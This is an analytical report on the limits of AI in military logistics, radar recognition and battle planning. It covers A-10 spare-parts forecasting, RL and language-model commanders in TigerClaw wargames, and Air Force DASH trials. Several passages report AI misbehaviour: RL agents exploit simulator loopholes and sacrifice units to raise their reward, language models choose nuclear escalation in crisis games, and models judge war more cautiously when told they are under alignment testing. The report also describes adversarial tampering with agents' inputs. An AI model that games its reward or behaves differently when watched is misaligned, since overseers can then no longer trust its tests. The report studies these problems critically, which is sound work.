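Predicting aircraft maintenance should be easier than problems in which an adversary tries to deceive the model. When a US Air Force unit deploys, it takes a package of spares meant to last 30 days, which should be large enough to keep its aircraft flying without wasting money on unneeded parts. In the predictive maintenance volume of RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024) trained several machine-learning models on historical records of the A-10C,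 a ground-attack jet, and compared the models' forecasts with those of the Air Force's current software.

That software developed from a 1970s model, according to Aerospace & Defense Technology's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Predictive Maintenance* (2024). It first forecasts how many of each part will fail in 30 days, then estimates the likely shortages and how many aircraft they would ground. Finally, it lists the purchases that would do most to keep aircraft flying.

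The forecast uses a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of random events that happen at a steady average rate. If a part fails twice a month on average, the formula gives a 14% chance of no failures in a month and a 5% chance of five or more, so four spares would be enough in about 95% of months.

Zhang and colleagues found that the current method predicted failures poorly for many parts. Machine learning predicted them better and so was much more cost-effective. But the current method came quite close to machine learning when they updated it with data. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from using the data, which the Air Force could do without machine learning.

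Staff had to extract the records by hand through scripts, drop-down lists and nested menus, and then clean them. The databases work well for managing repairs, but they were not designed for analyzing years of failures or training models. Zhang and colleagues considered AI practical only as a proof of concept until the Air Force builds a better way to collect the data.

### Why splitting the records leaves too little

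Zhang and colleagues advise against using AI for the next step, deciding which depot should send which parts to which base. Dividing the failures among depots and bases would leave too few examples of each kind for a model to learn anything useful.

When failure records are divided among bases and depots, a model could easily mistake a base's bad luck for a pattern. If a part fails 60 times a year across the whole fleet, the Poisson formula implies that chance alone would make the count vary by about √60, or 8 failures, which is 13% of the total. Ten equally busy bases would average six failures each, with chance variation of about 41%. If three depots shared the supply of each base equally, each pairing of depot and base would average two failures a year, and the variation would be about 71%.

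Monthly forecasts for a single base would be even harder. The base would average half a failure a month, so a program that always predicted zero failures would be right 61% of the time but would never order a spare.

Wartime demand is a separate problem that more peacetime records do not solve. In war, aircraft may fly more often, from rougher airfields and with battle damage. Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear whether packages based on peacetime data would be adequate, and that AI cannot estimate truly rare events, which war may make more common. They suggest penalising a model more for forecasting too few failures than too many. They also suggest survival analysis, which estimates the time until a part fails and can learn from parts that are still working. Both methods could help with rare failures, but neither can predict how much strain the next war will put on a particular part.

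Other military results are encouraging. The U.S. Army's *STRYKER READY* describes a test in which three machine-learning tools all beat the older methods at forecasting how many Stryker armoured vehicles would be ready for use. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which arranged for the Air Force to adopt a commercial prediction tool, reports that unscheduled maintenance on high-priority aircraft subsystems fell by 40% afterwards, though other changes in maintenance may have contributed to the drop. In August 2026, Air Force officials told DefenseScoop (2026) that most of the service's AI efforts in maintenance were still in experimentation or market research.

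### Radar images from new places

Image recognition provides the clearest measurements of how models perform when conditions change. Synthetic aperture radar is useful for finding vehicles because it can produce images of the ground at night and through cloud. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a large set of these images, taken from a drone and showing 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. It tested ten recognition methods while changing one condition at a time. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

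| Change between training and testing | Best accuracy of the ten methods |
|---|---|
| None | 96.4% |
| Different radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Different polarisation of the radar waves | 84.6% |
| Steeper view of the vehicle | 43.1% |
| More cluttered scene | 33.6% |
| Vehicle seen from other sides | 29.0% |

The methods performed fairly well when the sensor's settings changed but badly when the scene or viewpoint was new. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference.

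Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, investigated why recognition gets so much worse in new scenes. A modern network scored 96.8% on held-out images from the open ground where it had trained, but 22.8% on images from cities, factories and woodland. Shaya then blanked out the vehicles. When training and test images came from the same mix of scenes, a network that saw only the background still identified 63.3% of the missing vehicles. The backgrounds evidently differed enough between vehicle types for the network to distinguish the types without seeing the vehicles.

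In new scenes, the background reduced the network's accuracy, which rose from 22.8% to 30.8% when Shaya trained and tested it on the vehicle alone. Networks can also rely on the background in MSTAR, a set of images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used for more than 25 years. Networks score about 99% on it, and Shaya's network still scored 73.3% with the vehicles blanked out.

Gaps in a reference library caused a more dangerous kind of error. Shaya trained networks on images taken at two angles, but for some vehicle types supplied images from only one. When the angles were 45 degrees apart, the network correctly identified only 9% of images of these types from the missing angle. It mislabelled about 90% of them as other types, which it had been trained on from that angle. Its accuracy on those other types was 69%, so an operator could reasonably have thought it worked at that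 angle.

Shaya proposes a simple safeguard that doesn't require a better network. The radar operator knows the angle of each image, so software can compare it with the closest angle in the reference images of each possible vehicle and send the case to an analyst when the gap is large. The rule would not help with a new background, because no single number measures how unfamiliar a place is.

### Pooling, labelling and borrowing data

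If scarce or narrow data cause these failures, collecting more is the obvious remedy. In the *ATRNet-STAR* tests, methods trained on all five scenes reached 96%, against 34% for those trained on only the two simple ones. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the first group also had more than three times as many training images, and the random split probably put nearly identical pictures of the same vehicle in both training and testing. Still, training on the kinds of scenes that appear in the test clearly helps.

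Such data take a lot of labour to produce. For *ATRNet-STAR*, eight people spent six months acquiring the images, and 14 labellers and two inspectors worked on them for about four months. The team also knew where it had parked each vehicle. An army cannot arrange an enemy's vehicles in advance, and may never learn what some of the objects in its images were.

Adding the wrong kind of data can also make a model less accurate. Help Net Security's *Malware detectors trained on one dataset often stumble on another* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added disguised malware to a training set. The detector got better at detecting that kind of malware but worse on a large, more varied collection. Shaya saw a similar effect when the total number of images stayed fixed. A network trained on images taken at 30 degrees scored 71% on images taken at 45 degrees, but only 64% when half its training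 images were taken at 15 degrees instead.

Transfer learning takes a model trained on a related task and adapts it to a new one, so a few examples may be enough. For *ATRNet-STAR*, researchers trained models on the vehicle images and then fine-tuned them on other radar datasets with five examples of each class. The earlier training helped greatly with other vehicles and with aircraft, but little with ships at sea. Armed forces can expect transfer learning to help most when the original task closely resembles their own.

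General training on radar images did not solve the problem of new scenes. Shaya tested SARATR-X, a model already trained on about 180,000 radar images. It relied on the background even more than a network first trained on ordinary photographs did, and scored only 16.8% in new scenes. Shaya cautions against ranking the two models on this result because the official tests reversed their order, but neither did well in either set of tests.

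### Watching for drift and retraining

When the data keep changing, defenders can at least try to notice. Steier and colleagues recommend adding statistical checks such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares old and new data without needing labels. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software library, defines its measure as the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

KS = the largest value, over all x, of |F(x) − F_ref(x)|

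F(x) is the share of new records with a value of x or less, and F_ref(x) is the same share for the old records. If 40% of the old connections and 65% of the new ones lasted a second or less, and no other cut-off gives a bigger gap, KS is 0.25.

A program that checks 100 features this way, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will raise about five false alarms even if nothing has changed. Stricter thresholds prevent most of them but make small real changes easier to miss. The test also misses concept shift, because it checks only inputs, and it doesn't measure how much a change harms the model's performance. In the cyber tests described earlier, it might have flagged both the new timing and the new mix of traffic, though only the new mix seriously harmed performance.

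Retraining is the usual response to drift. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) tested it on Android malware detectors. The detectors became less resistant to deliberately altered apps as the apps got newer relative to the training data. Retraining on a growing set of apps reduced this loss but did not eliminate it.

Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful about spare parts, and suggest that regular retraining could keep their models adaptable in wartime. Their hope has some basis. A mechanic who replaces a broken pump immediately creates a correct label, so a model could learn from the first weeks of a war. But labels for malware may depend on several antivirus programs agreeing, and nobody may ever confirm what an enemy truck was carrying. How quickly correct labels arrive therefore matters as much as how often engineers retrain the models. Retraining also makes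 each model partly a new system, so trials of the old version are weaker evidence of how it will perform.

### Training without moving the data

Secrecy and poor communications often keep useful records at separate sites. Federated learning is meant to train a shared model without moving those records. In the basic form, each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a coordinator only the changes to the model's internal numbers. The coordinator averages the changes, usually giving more weight to sites with more data, and returns the updated model to all of them.

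In TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, Andreas Hellander described how this could work in war. He is the chief executive of Scaleout, which sells such systems to armed forces. Software at each site picks out the images most likely to improve the model, such as those showing unfamiliar objects, and a person labels them. Engineers retrain the model locally, test it and can run it alongside the old one before an operator approves it. A site that loses its link keeps using its last approved model and stores new data until the link returns.

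Hellander has a stake in the technology, and the evidence offered for it is limited. In a public demonstration with the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors, Scaleout's software ran without a connection at −18°C. The demonstration showed that a model can keep working in the cold while disconnected, which is useful, but it did not test whether several sites can train a better model together.

Federated learning also has limits that better radios would not remove. A desert site and a forest site may need different models, and averaging them could produce one that suits neither. The coordinator cannot inspect the secret records, so mislabelled or sabotaged data are harder to find. Hellander accepts that the model updates also need securing, checking and auditing. Federated learning would have done little to help the A-10 study, where the main obstacle was extracting usable records from the databases.

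### Decisions without an answer key

All these tests depend on knowing the right answer. Researchers knew which vehicle was in each radar image, and maintenance records showed which parts had failed. A commander's choice between two courses of action can't be checked this way, because the force carries out only one. If the attack succeeds, nobody learns whether fewer people would have died under the rejected plan.

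A model's accuracy on a single task is also a weak guide to the quality of decisions based on its output. A recogniser that is wrong two times out of three may do little harm if a pilot confirms every target by eye. One that misses only 2% of vehicles could ruin a plan if that 2% includes the enemy's only long-range missile battery. To compare whole plans, researchers need to replay the same battle many times with different choices, which is possible only in a simulator.

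## Experiments with AI commanders in simulated battles

Researchers can use a simulator to compare plans and also to generate training data that real wars do not provide. Programs that learn by trial and error often need millions of steps of experience, far more than any armed force could collect from exercises. A computer can simulate a battle in seconds, record what happened to every unit and start again.

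The limits of older planning software gave researchers another reason to try this. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) reviews American projects from the late 1990s onward that relied on methods such as optimisation and hand-built models. These tools worked well once engineers had described the problem precisely, but adding a new weapon or tactic took long and expensive manual work. Goecks and colleagues, at the US Army Research Laboratory, instead wanted an agent (a program that chooses actions) to learn from experience.

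### How an agent learns to cross a river

The researchers used TigerClaw, a scenario that Army specialists developed at a course for captains at Fort Moore, Georgia. A Blue Force of tanks, infantry vehicles, mortars and aircraft must cross a wadi, or dry riverbed, and defeat the Red Force defending the far side. Vehicles can cross at only a few points. To simulate the battle, the researchers modified *StarCraft II*, a commercial strategy game, giving its science-fiction units military symbols and roughly realistic speeds and ranges.

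Reinforcement learning divides the battle into steps. At each step the agent observes what it can of the battle's state, such as the positions and health of the units in view. It then chooses an action, such as sending tanks to attack toward one of the crossings. The simulator works out the next state and gives the agent a numerical reward. In the *StarCraft II* version, the agent gained 10 points when Blue forces crossed the wadi and lost 10 when they retreated. It also gained 10 points for each Red unit destroyed and lost 10 for each Blue one.

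The agent tries to maximise its total reward, G, and usually counts later rewards for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps later counts for about 37% as much. A lower γ favours quick gains, so the choice of γ can change an agent's tactics.

Goecks and colleagues trained their agents with an "actor-critic" method. One part of the program, the actor, gives each possible action a probability, and another, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow from the current state. Training makes an action more likely in similar states if it brings more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely if it brings less. Nobody has to label the right order for each moment, so the lack of labelled battle records doesn't prevent training. However, the agent starts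 out acting almost at random. In *StarCraft II*, it needed more than 40 million steps, or about five days of computing, to reach satisfactory results.

### Results from 2021

The researchers also built TigerClaw in OpSim, a simulator the military uses for planning, with different rewards. The agent gained 1 point for destroying an enemy unit, lost 1 for losing its own, and gained or lost half a point for damage. It also received a small penalty at every step for its distance from the goal.

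The OpSim agent trained on 212,000 battles in 44 hours, using 39 copies of the simulator at once. One TigerClaw mission takes about eight hours in real time, so fighting 212,000 of them in full, one after another, would take more than 190 years.

Goecks and colleagues then ran 100 test battles and compared the agent with a rule-based commander that military specialists had built from doctrine. Under the agent, average friendly losses fell from about 4 units to 0.4, while enemy losses rose from 5.4 to 8.4. The agent had learned to use its tanks and fighting infantry in combat and to keep vulnerable units out of the battle.

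The improvement was large, but it was measured against only one set of rules and in the same scenario the agent had trained on. A hundred test battles are enough to measure average losses in TigerClaw fairly well, but they provide little evidence about how the agent would perform at a different river or against a differently equipped enemy.

The comparison with a person was much weaker. In *StarCraft II*, the agent scored slightly higher than a human player and lost fewer units, but the human played only 10 battles. If a player's score typically varied by 50 points from one battle to the next, chance would typically shift a 10-battle average by about 16 points, compared with 5 points for a 100-battle average. Ten battles by one player are also little evidence of how well other people would do. Goecks and colleagues conclude that such agents can significantly outperform human baselines, which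 is more than this comparison supports.

Simulators have since become a priority for the services. *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system* (Stassis, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the US Air Force was looking for simulations that run 10,000 times faster than real time. At that speed, a 24-hour battle would take less than nine seconds. Agents could practise in far more battles, but each would still follow the simulator's rules, including any that are wrong.

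### Loopholes and sacrificed units

In early experiments, Goecks and colleagues found an agent driving armoured vehicles across impassable terrain. A flaw in the simulator allowed this, and nothing discouraged the agent from exploiting it, because the agent learns only from rewards and has no separate information about what a tank can do. Researchers often miss such exploits during training because a rising score looks like progress, and find them only by examining the trained agent's behaviour. A RAND comparison of games with command tasks, which Goecks and colleagues cite, also found that AI agents regularly exploit fixed rules.

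An AI commander can exploit a simulator's errors even when there is no obvious loophole. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good in reality, but the simulator misjudges each plan's chance of success by a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the plan that scores highest will look about 16 points better than it is, because it is the one the simulator overestimates most. Running each plan more times will not help if the errors come from the simulator's rules. A second simulator with different flaws might expose some of them.

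The agents also sacrificed units for a higher final score. Suppose the *StarCraft II* agent sends one unit across the wadi, and it destroys one Red unit before being lost. The agent gains 10 points for the crossing and 10 for the Red unit, then loses 10 for its own unit, for a total of 10. If the unit stays on its own side, the agent scores nothing. The reward therefore favours the sacrifice despite the penalty for losses.

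Raising the penalty to 30 points would turn that trade into a loss of 10. But the agent might then refuse to cross when a commander would accept the risk. Goecks and colleagues say the balance is hard to get right because the reward has to cover several goals at once. Human commanders also accept losses, but they can consider things this score leaves out, such as whether a crew can be rescued or whether the unit will be needed next week.

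### Small changes to the agent's information

These agents trained and fought with uncorrupted information. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare et al., 2023) tested what happens when an enemy tampers with that information. Its agents commanded five groups of Blue units. Each group could do nothing or attack toward one of nine regions of the map, which allows 100,000 combinations of orders.

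The experiments used two scenarios, TigerClaw and a battle in which Blue defends Fort Irwin in California. In each scenario, researchers trained one agent with A3C and another with PPO, a method that limits how much each round of training can change the agent. A simulated attacker then made small changes to the data before they reached the agent, aiming to cause bad decisions without a person noticing anything wrong. All four agents fought 100 battles at each level of this disturbance.

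In three of the four cases, rewards fell steeply even with small changes. In TigerClaw, the disturbed PPO agent sent troops to parts of the map where there were no enemies. Some units moved back and forth around one spot. The aircraft, which were critical to winning, finished with an average of 2% of their health. In the Fort Irwin battle, Blue units retreated from an enemy they would otherwise have attacked. Results varied widely when the changes were small, so an attacker could not have counted on success in any particular battle.

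The A3C agent in TigerClaw resisted even larger changes, but it scored much lower than the PPO agent when nobody interfered. To test whether the training method explained its resistance, Dabholkar and colleagues stopped training a PPO agent early, when its scores were about as low. This partly trained agent was also more resistant than the fully trained one.

A likely reason is that the weaker agents' choices depended less on the details of their input, so small changes usually left their orders the same. Dabholkar and colleagues left the link between training quality and resistance for later work. Stopping training early is a poor remedy because the resistant agents were worse commanders to begin with.

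The experiment assumed an attacker who had full knowledge of the agent's neural network and could alter its data during the battle. An enemy with that much access might have easier ways to do harm, such as shutting the system down. The attacker also chose changes meant to mislead the agent, so the results do not show that ordinary sensor noise would do as much damage. They do show that an agent's high score with clean data is a poor guide to how it will perform when someone tampers with its inputs.

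### Plans from a language model

Large language models made it possible to plan battles without first training on simulated ones. In *COA-GPT* (2024), Goecks and Waytowich gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a description of the TigerClaw mission, the terrain and both forces, along with excerpts from military doctrine. Within seconds, the model produced a course of action with one command for each of the 16 friendly units. A person could then ask for changes in ordinary language. Another version used a model that could also read a map image.

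COA-GPT's main AI rival came from *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration* (2022), which used one human demonstration to organise an agent's training into a series of lessons. That agent needed 112,000 simulated battles. Even without human feedback, the text version of COA-GPT had a higher average score than this agent and the other trained agents.

After human feedback, the best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4% below a human expert who played the scenario 15 times. It also lost more friendly units than the other methods, while the expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemies. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this was partly because COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start, whereas the expert and the trained agents could give new orders throughout the battle.

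The comparison also favored COA-GPT in other ways. The model received the exact position of every enemy unit, and the enemy held fixed defensive positions, apart from one aircraft unit on a fixed patrol. Every plan received the same human feedback, which was first to send both friendly aircraft units against the enemy aircraft, and then to divide most of the other forces into two groups and attack the enemy artillery. Higher scores after this feedback show that the model could follow good advice, but part of the improvement came from the advice itself.

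Each version of COA-GPT wrote five plans and ran each one 10 times. Because *StarCraft II* is mostly deterministic, runs of the same plan give similar results, so the 50 runs are closer to five independent tests than to 50.

Goecks and Waytowich say that COA-GPT can adapt to new terrain and forces without retraining. This is plausible, because a user only has to change the description, but Goecks and Waytowich tested only one scenario. COA-GPT used GPT-4 Turbo, which is much weaker than the models available in late 2026, so newer models might plan better. *IFPV* (2026) describes a more elaborate design in which language models draft plans that must stay within limits on space, resources and coordination, and a detailed simulation then checks the plans.

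### Language models and military experts

Newer models do very well when military experts question them about strategy. The US Army War College (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both earned an A-minus on the oral examination that its students, who are senior officers, must pass. Faculty grade strategic thinking, communication and use of what the course taught, and students need at least a B in all three. Faculty later examined models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI and failed none of them. These results show that the models can discuss strategy at the level the college expects of its students, but not how they would command against an opponent who reacts.

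Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis (2026), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making*, compared models with officers more directly. They wrote 10 scenarios based on real battles and removed the names, dates and places so that the models could not recall what had happened. When asked, the models failed to identify any of the battles. The models and officers then analysed the same scenarios, including how events such as a supply failure would affect what followed. Doumanas and colleagues concluded that the models could provide valuable support, but that it was too early to let AI command on its own.

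They judged the answers partly by how well these matched what actually happened and why. That is a sensible way to judge explanations of a battle, but a weaker way to judge plans, because a good plan can fail through bad luck.

Games in which an opponent can win are a harder test. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) tested a language-model agent in 16 wargame scenarios against two demonstration opponents. The agent's average win rate ranged from 5% to 65%, depending on the scenario. In one scenario, it won every game against one opponent and none against the other, a difference that an overall average would have hidden. However, the two opponents controlled opposite sides, so the scenario itself may simply favour one side.

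Simpler games can show more clearly what goes wrong. *Not Yet* (2026) describes a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a fixed force among several battlefields without knowing how their opponents will divide theirs. People did better than the language models, whose plans were legal and looked plausible but were less well suited to what opponents did. The human players were not military experts, so a comparison with experts might have gone differently.

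Models may also choose more aggressive actions than people do. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, summarises a 2024 wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The language models in that game were significantly more aggressive than the national security experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. The models also failed to account properly for differences between opponents. These were older models, and nobody knows whether their choices or the experts' would have worked out better in a real crisis.

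Agreement between models and people can also fall during a game. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices that groups of American students had received in crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but only 16% to 33% of the time in the second. A test of the first round alone would therefore have overstated how closely the models matched the students. The students were not experts, and agreeing with them does not make a choice correct.

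### Objectives and signs of a test

Small differences in how researchers set up a game can change the result completely. In Payne's experiment, three leading models played 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. Panda and Reddie (2026) report in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. They argue that games between models provide evidence about models and cannot replace human players when the aim is to learn how people behave.

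War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* reports a different result from a similar crisis. Its AI players avoided war in the first two versions of the game, even after one country received new nuclear weapons. In the third version, the researchers told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. The researchers ran each version only a few times, and the game differed from Payne's in other ways, so the cause remains uncertain. But a written objective may work like a reward in TigerClaw. If the objective mentions only winning the dispute, a model may give too little weight to the harm done in winning it.

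A model may also behave differently when told it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The models received forecasts of the chance of success, public support, casualties and economic cost. In half the trials, Chupilkin added a sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. Every model's rating fell in those trials, and the average dropped from 20.7 to 7.3.

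The sentence also changed which forecasts most affected the models' choices. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 when it was included. These were simple, artificial choices, and the experiment does not show that any model was trying to deceive. But a planning model that looks cautious in an obvious safety test may be less cautious in a headquarters. Testers can check for this by giving a model the same case with and without signs that it is a test.

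### Training for worse conditions

Simulated data would be more useful if they prepared agents for unusual conditions. In *Data-Driven Distributed Common Operational Picture from Heterogeneous Platforms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sur, Raghavan and colleagues (2024) measured this in TigerClaw and two other *StarCraft II* battles. In TigerClaw, Blue won by destroying 80% of the Red units. Each win rate was an average over 5,000 battles.

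In one experiment, Sur and colleagues reduced how far units could see in TigerClaw. Agents that did not communicate won 88% of battles at the range they had trained with, but only 43% at a third of that range. Communication clearly helped in TigerClaw. Agents trained to exchange short coded messages and build a shared picture of where every unit was won 90% of battles at the normal range and 64% at the shortest. Agents that used a simpler method, sharing their raw observations, won 65% at the shortest range, so the more complicated method had no advantage there.

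Another experiment took away satellite navigation. The results show both how much this hurt and how much the agents gained from training without it:

| Battle | Trained and tested with navigation | Trained with it, tested without | Trained and tested without |
|---|---|---|---|
| TigerClaw | 87% | 73% | 88% |
| Air and ground search | 97% | 68% | 94% |
| Fighting withdrawal | 93% | 70% | 70% |

In two of the battles, agents that had trained without navigation performed about as well as agents that had navigation. In the third, this training made no difference, perhaps because the task was harder without navigation. Varied training can therefore be very effective, but only if the designers know what to vary. They can easily foresee jamming of satellite navigation, but may not foresee a new enemy tactic.

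Changing the starting positions gave a more mixed result. In TigerClaw, the agents with a shared picture still won 91% and 86% of battles from two new sets of positions, compared with 91% from the usual ones. In the fighting withdrawal, their win rate fell from 100% to between 54% and 78%. Agents without any communication did better, winning 75% to 91%, so a remedy that works in one battle may worsen results in another.

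Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021) extend the idea of varied training in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, arguing that a command system should deliberately expose itself to small shocks, record what happened and prepare for worse ones. The navigation results give this idea some support, since agents that had trained for the loss usually coped with it. But the argument is conceptual, and small shocks chosen in advance may not resemble the surprises of a war.

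Training on disturbed inputs applies the same idea to tampering by altering some of the training data and teaching the agent to choose well anyway. Dabholkar and colleagues consider this promising but did not test it, so its value in TigerClaw is unknown. Adding disguised malware to a detector's training data has had mixed results, and an agent trained against one form of tampering may likewise remain vulnerable to another.

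### Uncertainty and declining to answer

If an agent can't handle every situation, it would help to know when it is likely to be wrong. Sur and colleagues drew an ellipse around each unit in the shared picture to show how much the agents disagreed about its position. A small ellipse meant their estimates were close together.

Close agreement between the agents can be misleading, however, because they used the same trained network and exchanged messages, so they could all repeat one mistaken report. In TigerClaw, the picture showed friendly units accurately but enemies beyond visual range inaccurately, which is where a commander most needs help. It also sometimes showed destroyed units as still alive, an error that an ellipse showing uncertainty about position would not reveal. In one example, it showed four Red units, two of which were already dead, and left out another that was alive. Sur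 and colleagues added a training penalty for this kind of error.

Testers can check a planner's uncertainty estimates by comparing them with the results. If the planner assigns each of 100 plans an 80% chance of success, about 80 should succeed. But a planner that passes this test in a simulator may still be overconfident in a war, because its estimates reflect only the variation it has encountered.

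A system that estimates its confidence well can decline to answer when that confidence is low. Suppose a planner gives 100 recommendations, of which 20 are bad. If it declines 30 cases, including 15 of the bad ones, only 5 of the remaining 70 recommendations are bad, and the error rate falls from 20% to about 7%. Staff must then handle the 30 declined cases, half of which the planner would have gotten wrong. If these all arrive during a crisis, the staff may not have time.

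The agents that Goecks, Dabholkar and their colleagues trained had no way to hand a decision back. Some could order a unit to do nothing, but they chose this action, like any other, to maximize reward. Because an idle unit may be in great danger, a system that declines to decide needs a safe fallback, such as an earlier plan or an officer who is ready to take over. The TigerClaw experiments do not show how well such a fallback would work. The ability to decline would also not protect against every form of tampering, since misleading data might lead the system to give a bad order with high confidence.

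### What the simulators leave out

TigerClaw is also a much smaller problem than a multi-domain operation. It combines land and air forces but has no ships or cyberattacks, and it involves space only in the tests of satellite navigation. None of the rewards counted harm to civilians. The experiments provide almost no evidence about whether an agent could time a cyberattack, a naval missile strike and a ground assault to support one another.

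Even the land battle was only partly realistic. A *StarCraft II* unit usually had a single weapon, while a real company has several kinds. Goecks and colleagues took weapon ranges from public sources but had to estimate damage and health, and chose values to make the battle challenging for both sides. That makes sense in a game for training agents, but it means the casualty figures cannot predict losses in a real crossing.

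Small errors can add up over a long battle. If a simulator had a 1% chance of departing from reality in some important way at each step, it would have about a 5% chance of completing 300 steps without doing so. Many departures would do no harm, and an agent that keeps receiving new information can correct for some of them. A plan like COA-GPT's cannot adapt in this way because all its orders are fixed at the start.

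Researchers could measure part of the simulation gap without a war by training an agent in one simulator and testing it in another. TigerClaw exists in both *StarCraft II* and OpSim, but Goecks and colleagues trained a separate agent for each, with different inputs, actions and rewards. Their results therefore don't show whether the tactics that worked so well in OpSim would work in another simulator. Such a test would cost much less than a field exercise, but it could miss errors caused by wrong assumptions built into both simulators.

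The largest omission is an enemy that learns. In the TigerClaw experiments, Red followed a script or other fixed rules, so it did not adapt when Blue kept using the same crossing. A real defender might mine that crossing, leave another one apparently open, or pretend to retreat. An agent may learn very little about deception from hundreds of thousands of battles against fixed rules, even if it learns a great deal about the rules themselves.

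*Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes a Marine Corps University contest scheduled to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. Service members, government civilians and defence contractors will play online against an AI opponent in battles involving drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The company Strategy Robot designed the AI to adapt its plans to a thinking adversary. The tournament could show whether people find weaknesses that scripted opponents missed, especially if they can play the same AI repeatedly and share what they learn. It would not show how well officers work with an AI on their own side, which the Air Force has begun to study in planning trials with serving crews.

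## Air Force trials of AI planning with human crews

The US Air Force tests planning software with serving crews in two-week trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Companies and military programmers write software for one narrow decision. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, then use it in a simulated battle and tell the programmers what is wrong with it.

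The Air Force divides command and control into 52 choices for these trials, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The first three trials each covered one choice, and the 2026 trials began to combine choices.

| Trial | Decision the software supported | Teams writing software | Crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | What can and should be done about a target or unit | Four companies, one military team | US and Canadian |
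| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which available weapon would best destroy a target | Six companies, one military team | US |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | How to combine forces, routes and timing into a course of action | Six companies, one military team | US, Canadian and British |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three decisions in sequence | Six companies, one military team | US Air Force and Space Force |
| DASH, July 2026 | What to do about a target, and courses of action | Several companies | US Air Force and Space Force |

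The Air Force runs the trials at unclassified sites in Las Vegas so that companies and allies can join easily. It has kept the companies' names secret, and it does not appear to have published a technical report with sample sizes or the rules for scoring a plan. Most of the published figures come from its press releases and from interviews with the officers in charge, who want the programme to continue.

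### DASH 1: a first comparison

The software in DASH 1 had to work out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable, from attacking a target to rescuing or resupplying a friendly unit. Crews first worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then similar but not identical scenarios with the new software.

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official press release, reports that crews made decisions seven times faster on average with the software. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the crews did without it and produced three times as many valid solutions. Its error rate was on par with theirs after about a week of coding.

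Because the crews worked without the software first, some of the improvement may have come from practice. Practice is unlikely to make trained people seven times faster, but it could easily hide or create a small difference in accuracy. Having half the crews start with the software would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

### DASH 2: fast answers and a cloudy sky

Choosing weapons for a difficult task can take time. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that such a task may need weapons on two aircraft, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link between them. The options in DASH 2 also included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities. The software read each order and ranked the available weapons. Programmers often sat beside the crews during 45-minute practice runs, improving the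 software as the crews used it.

The software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as crews working alone, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, put the speed gain at 16 times. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on that team, gave different figures in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that the software took about 8 seconds and produced 10 courses of action, while the operators took 16 minutes and produced 3.

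According to Claude's figures, the software was 120 times faster but produced only about three times as many options. The officers may have been describing different tools or different parts of the task. The software was much faster in all the accounts, but nobody outside the programme can say by how much without the underlying data.

Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A crew that spent ten seconds checking each solution would need 50 minutes for a single problem, so in practice the crew depends on the software's ranking. The most useful measure would be how often the first few options were sound, but the Air Force has not reported this.

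Officials said the software was about as accurate as humans. Claude said the software's courses of action "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future. Both statements can be true, because the crews' own plans may have been flawed about as often.

Claude gave the example of a plan that assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud. Infrared sensors detect heat, and cloud can block their view. A crew member who checked only the weapon's range and its effect on the target would have missed the problem. Claude thought the teams had too little time to build in checks. A rule against using infrared weapons in cloud is easy to write, but it is much harder to think of every such rule before a war.

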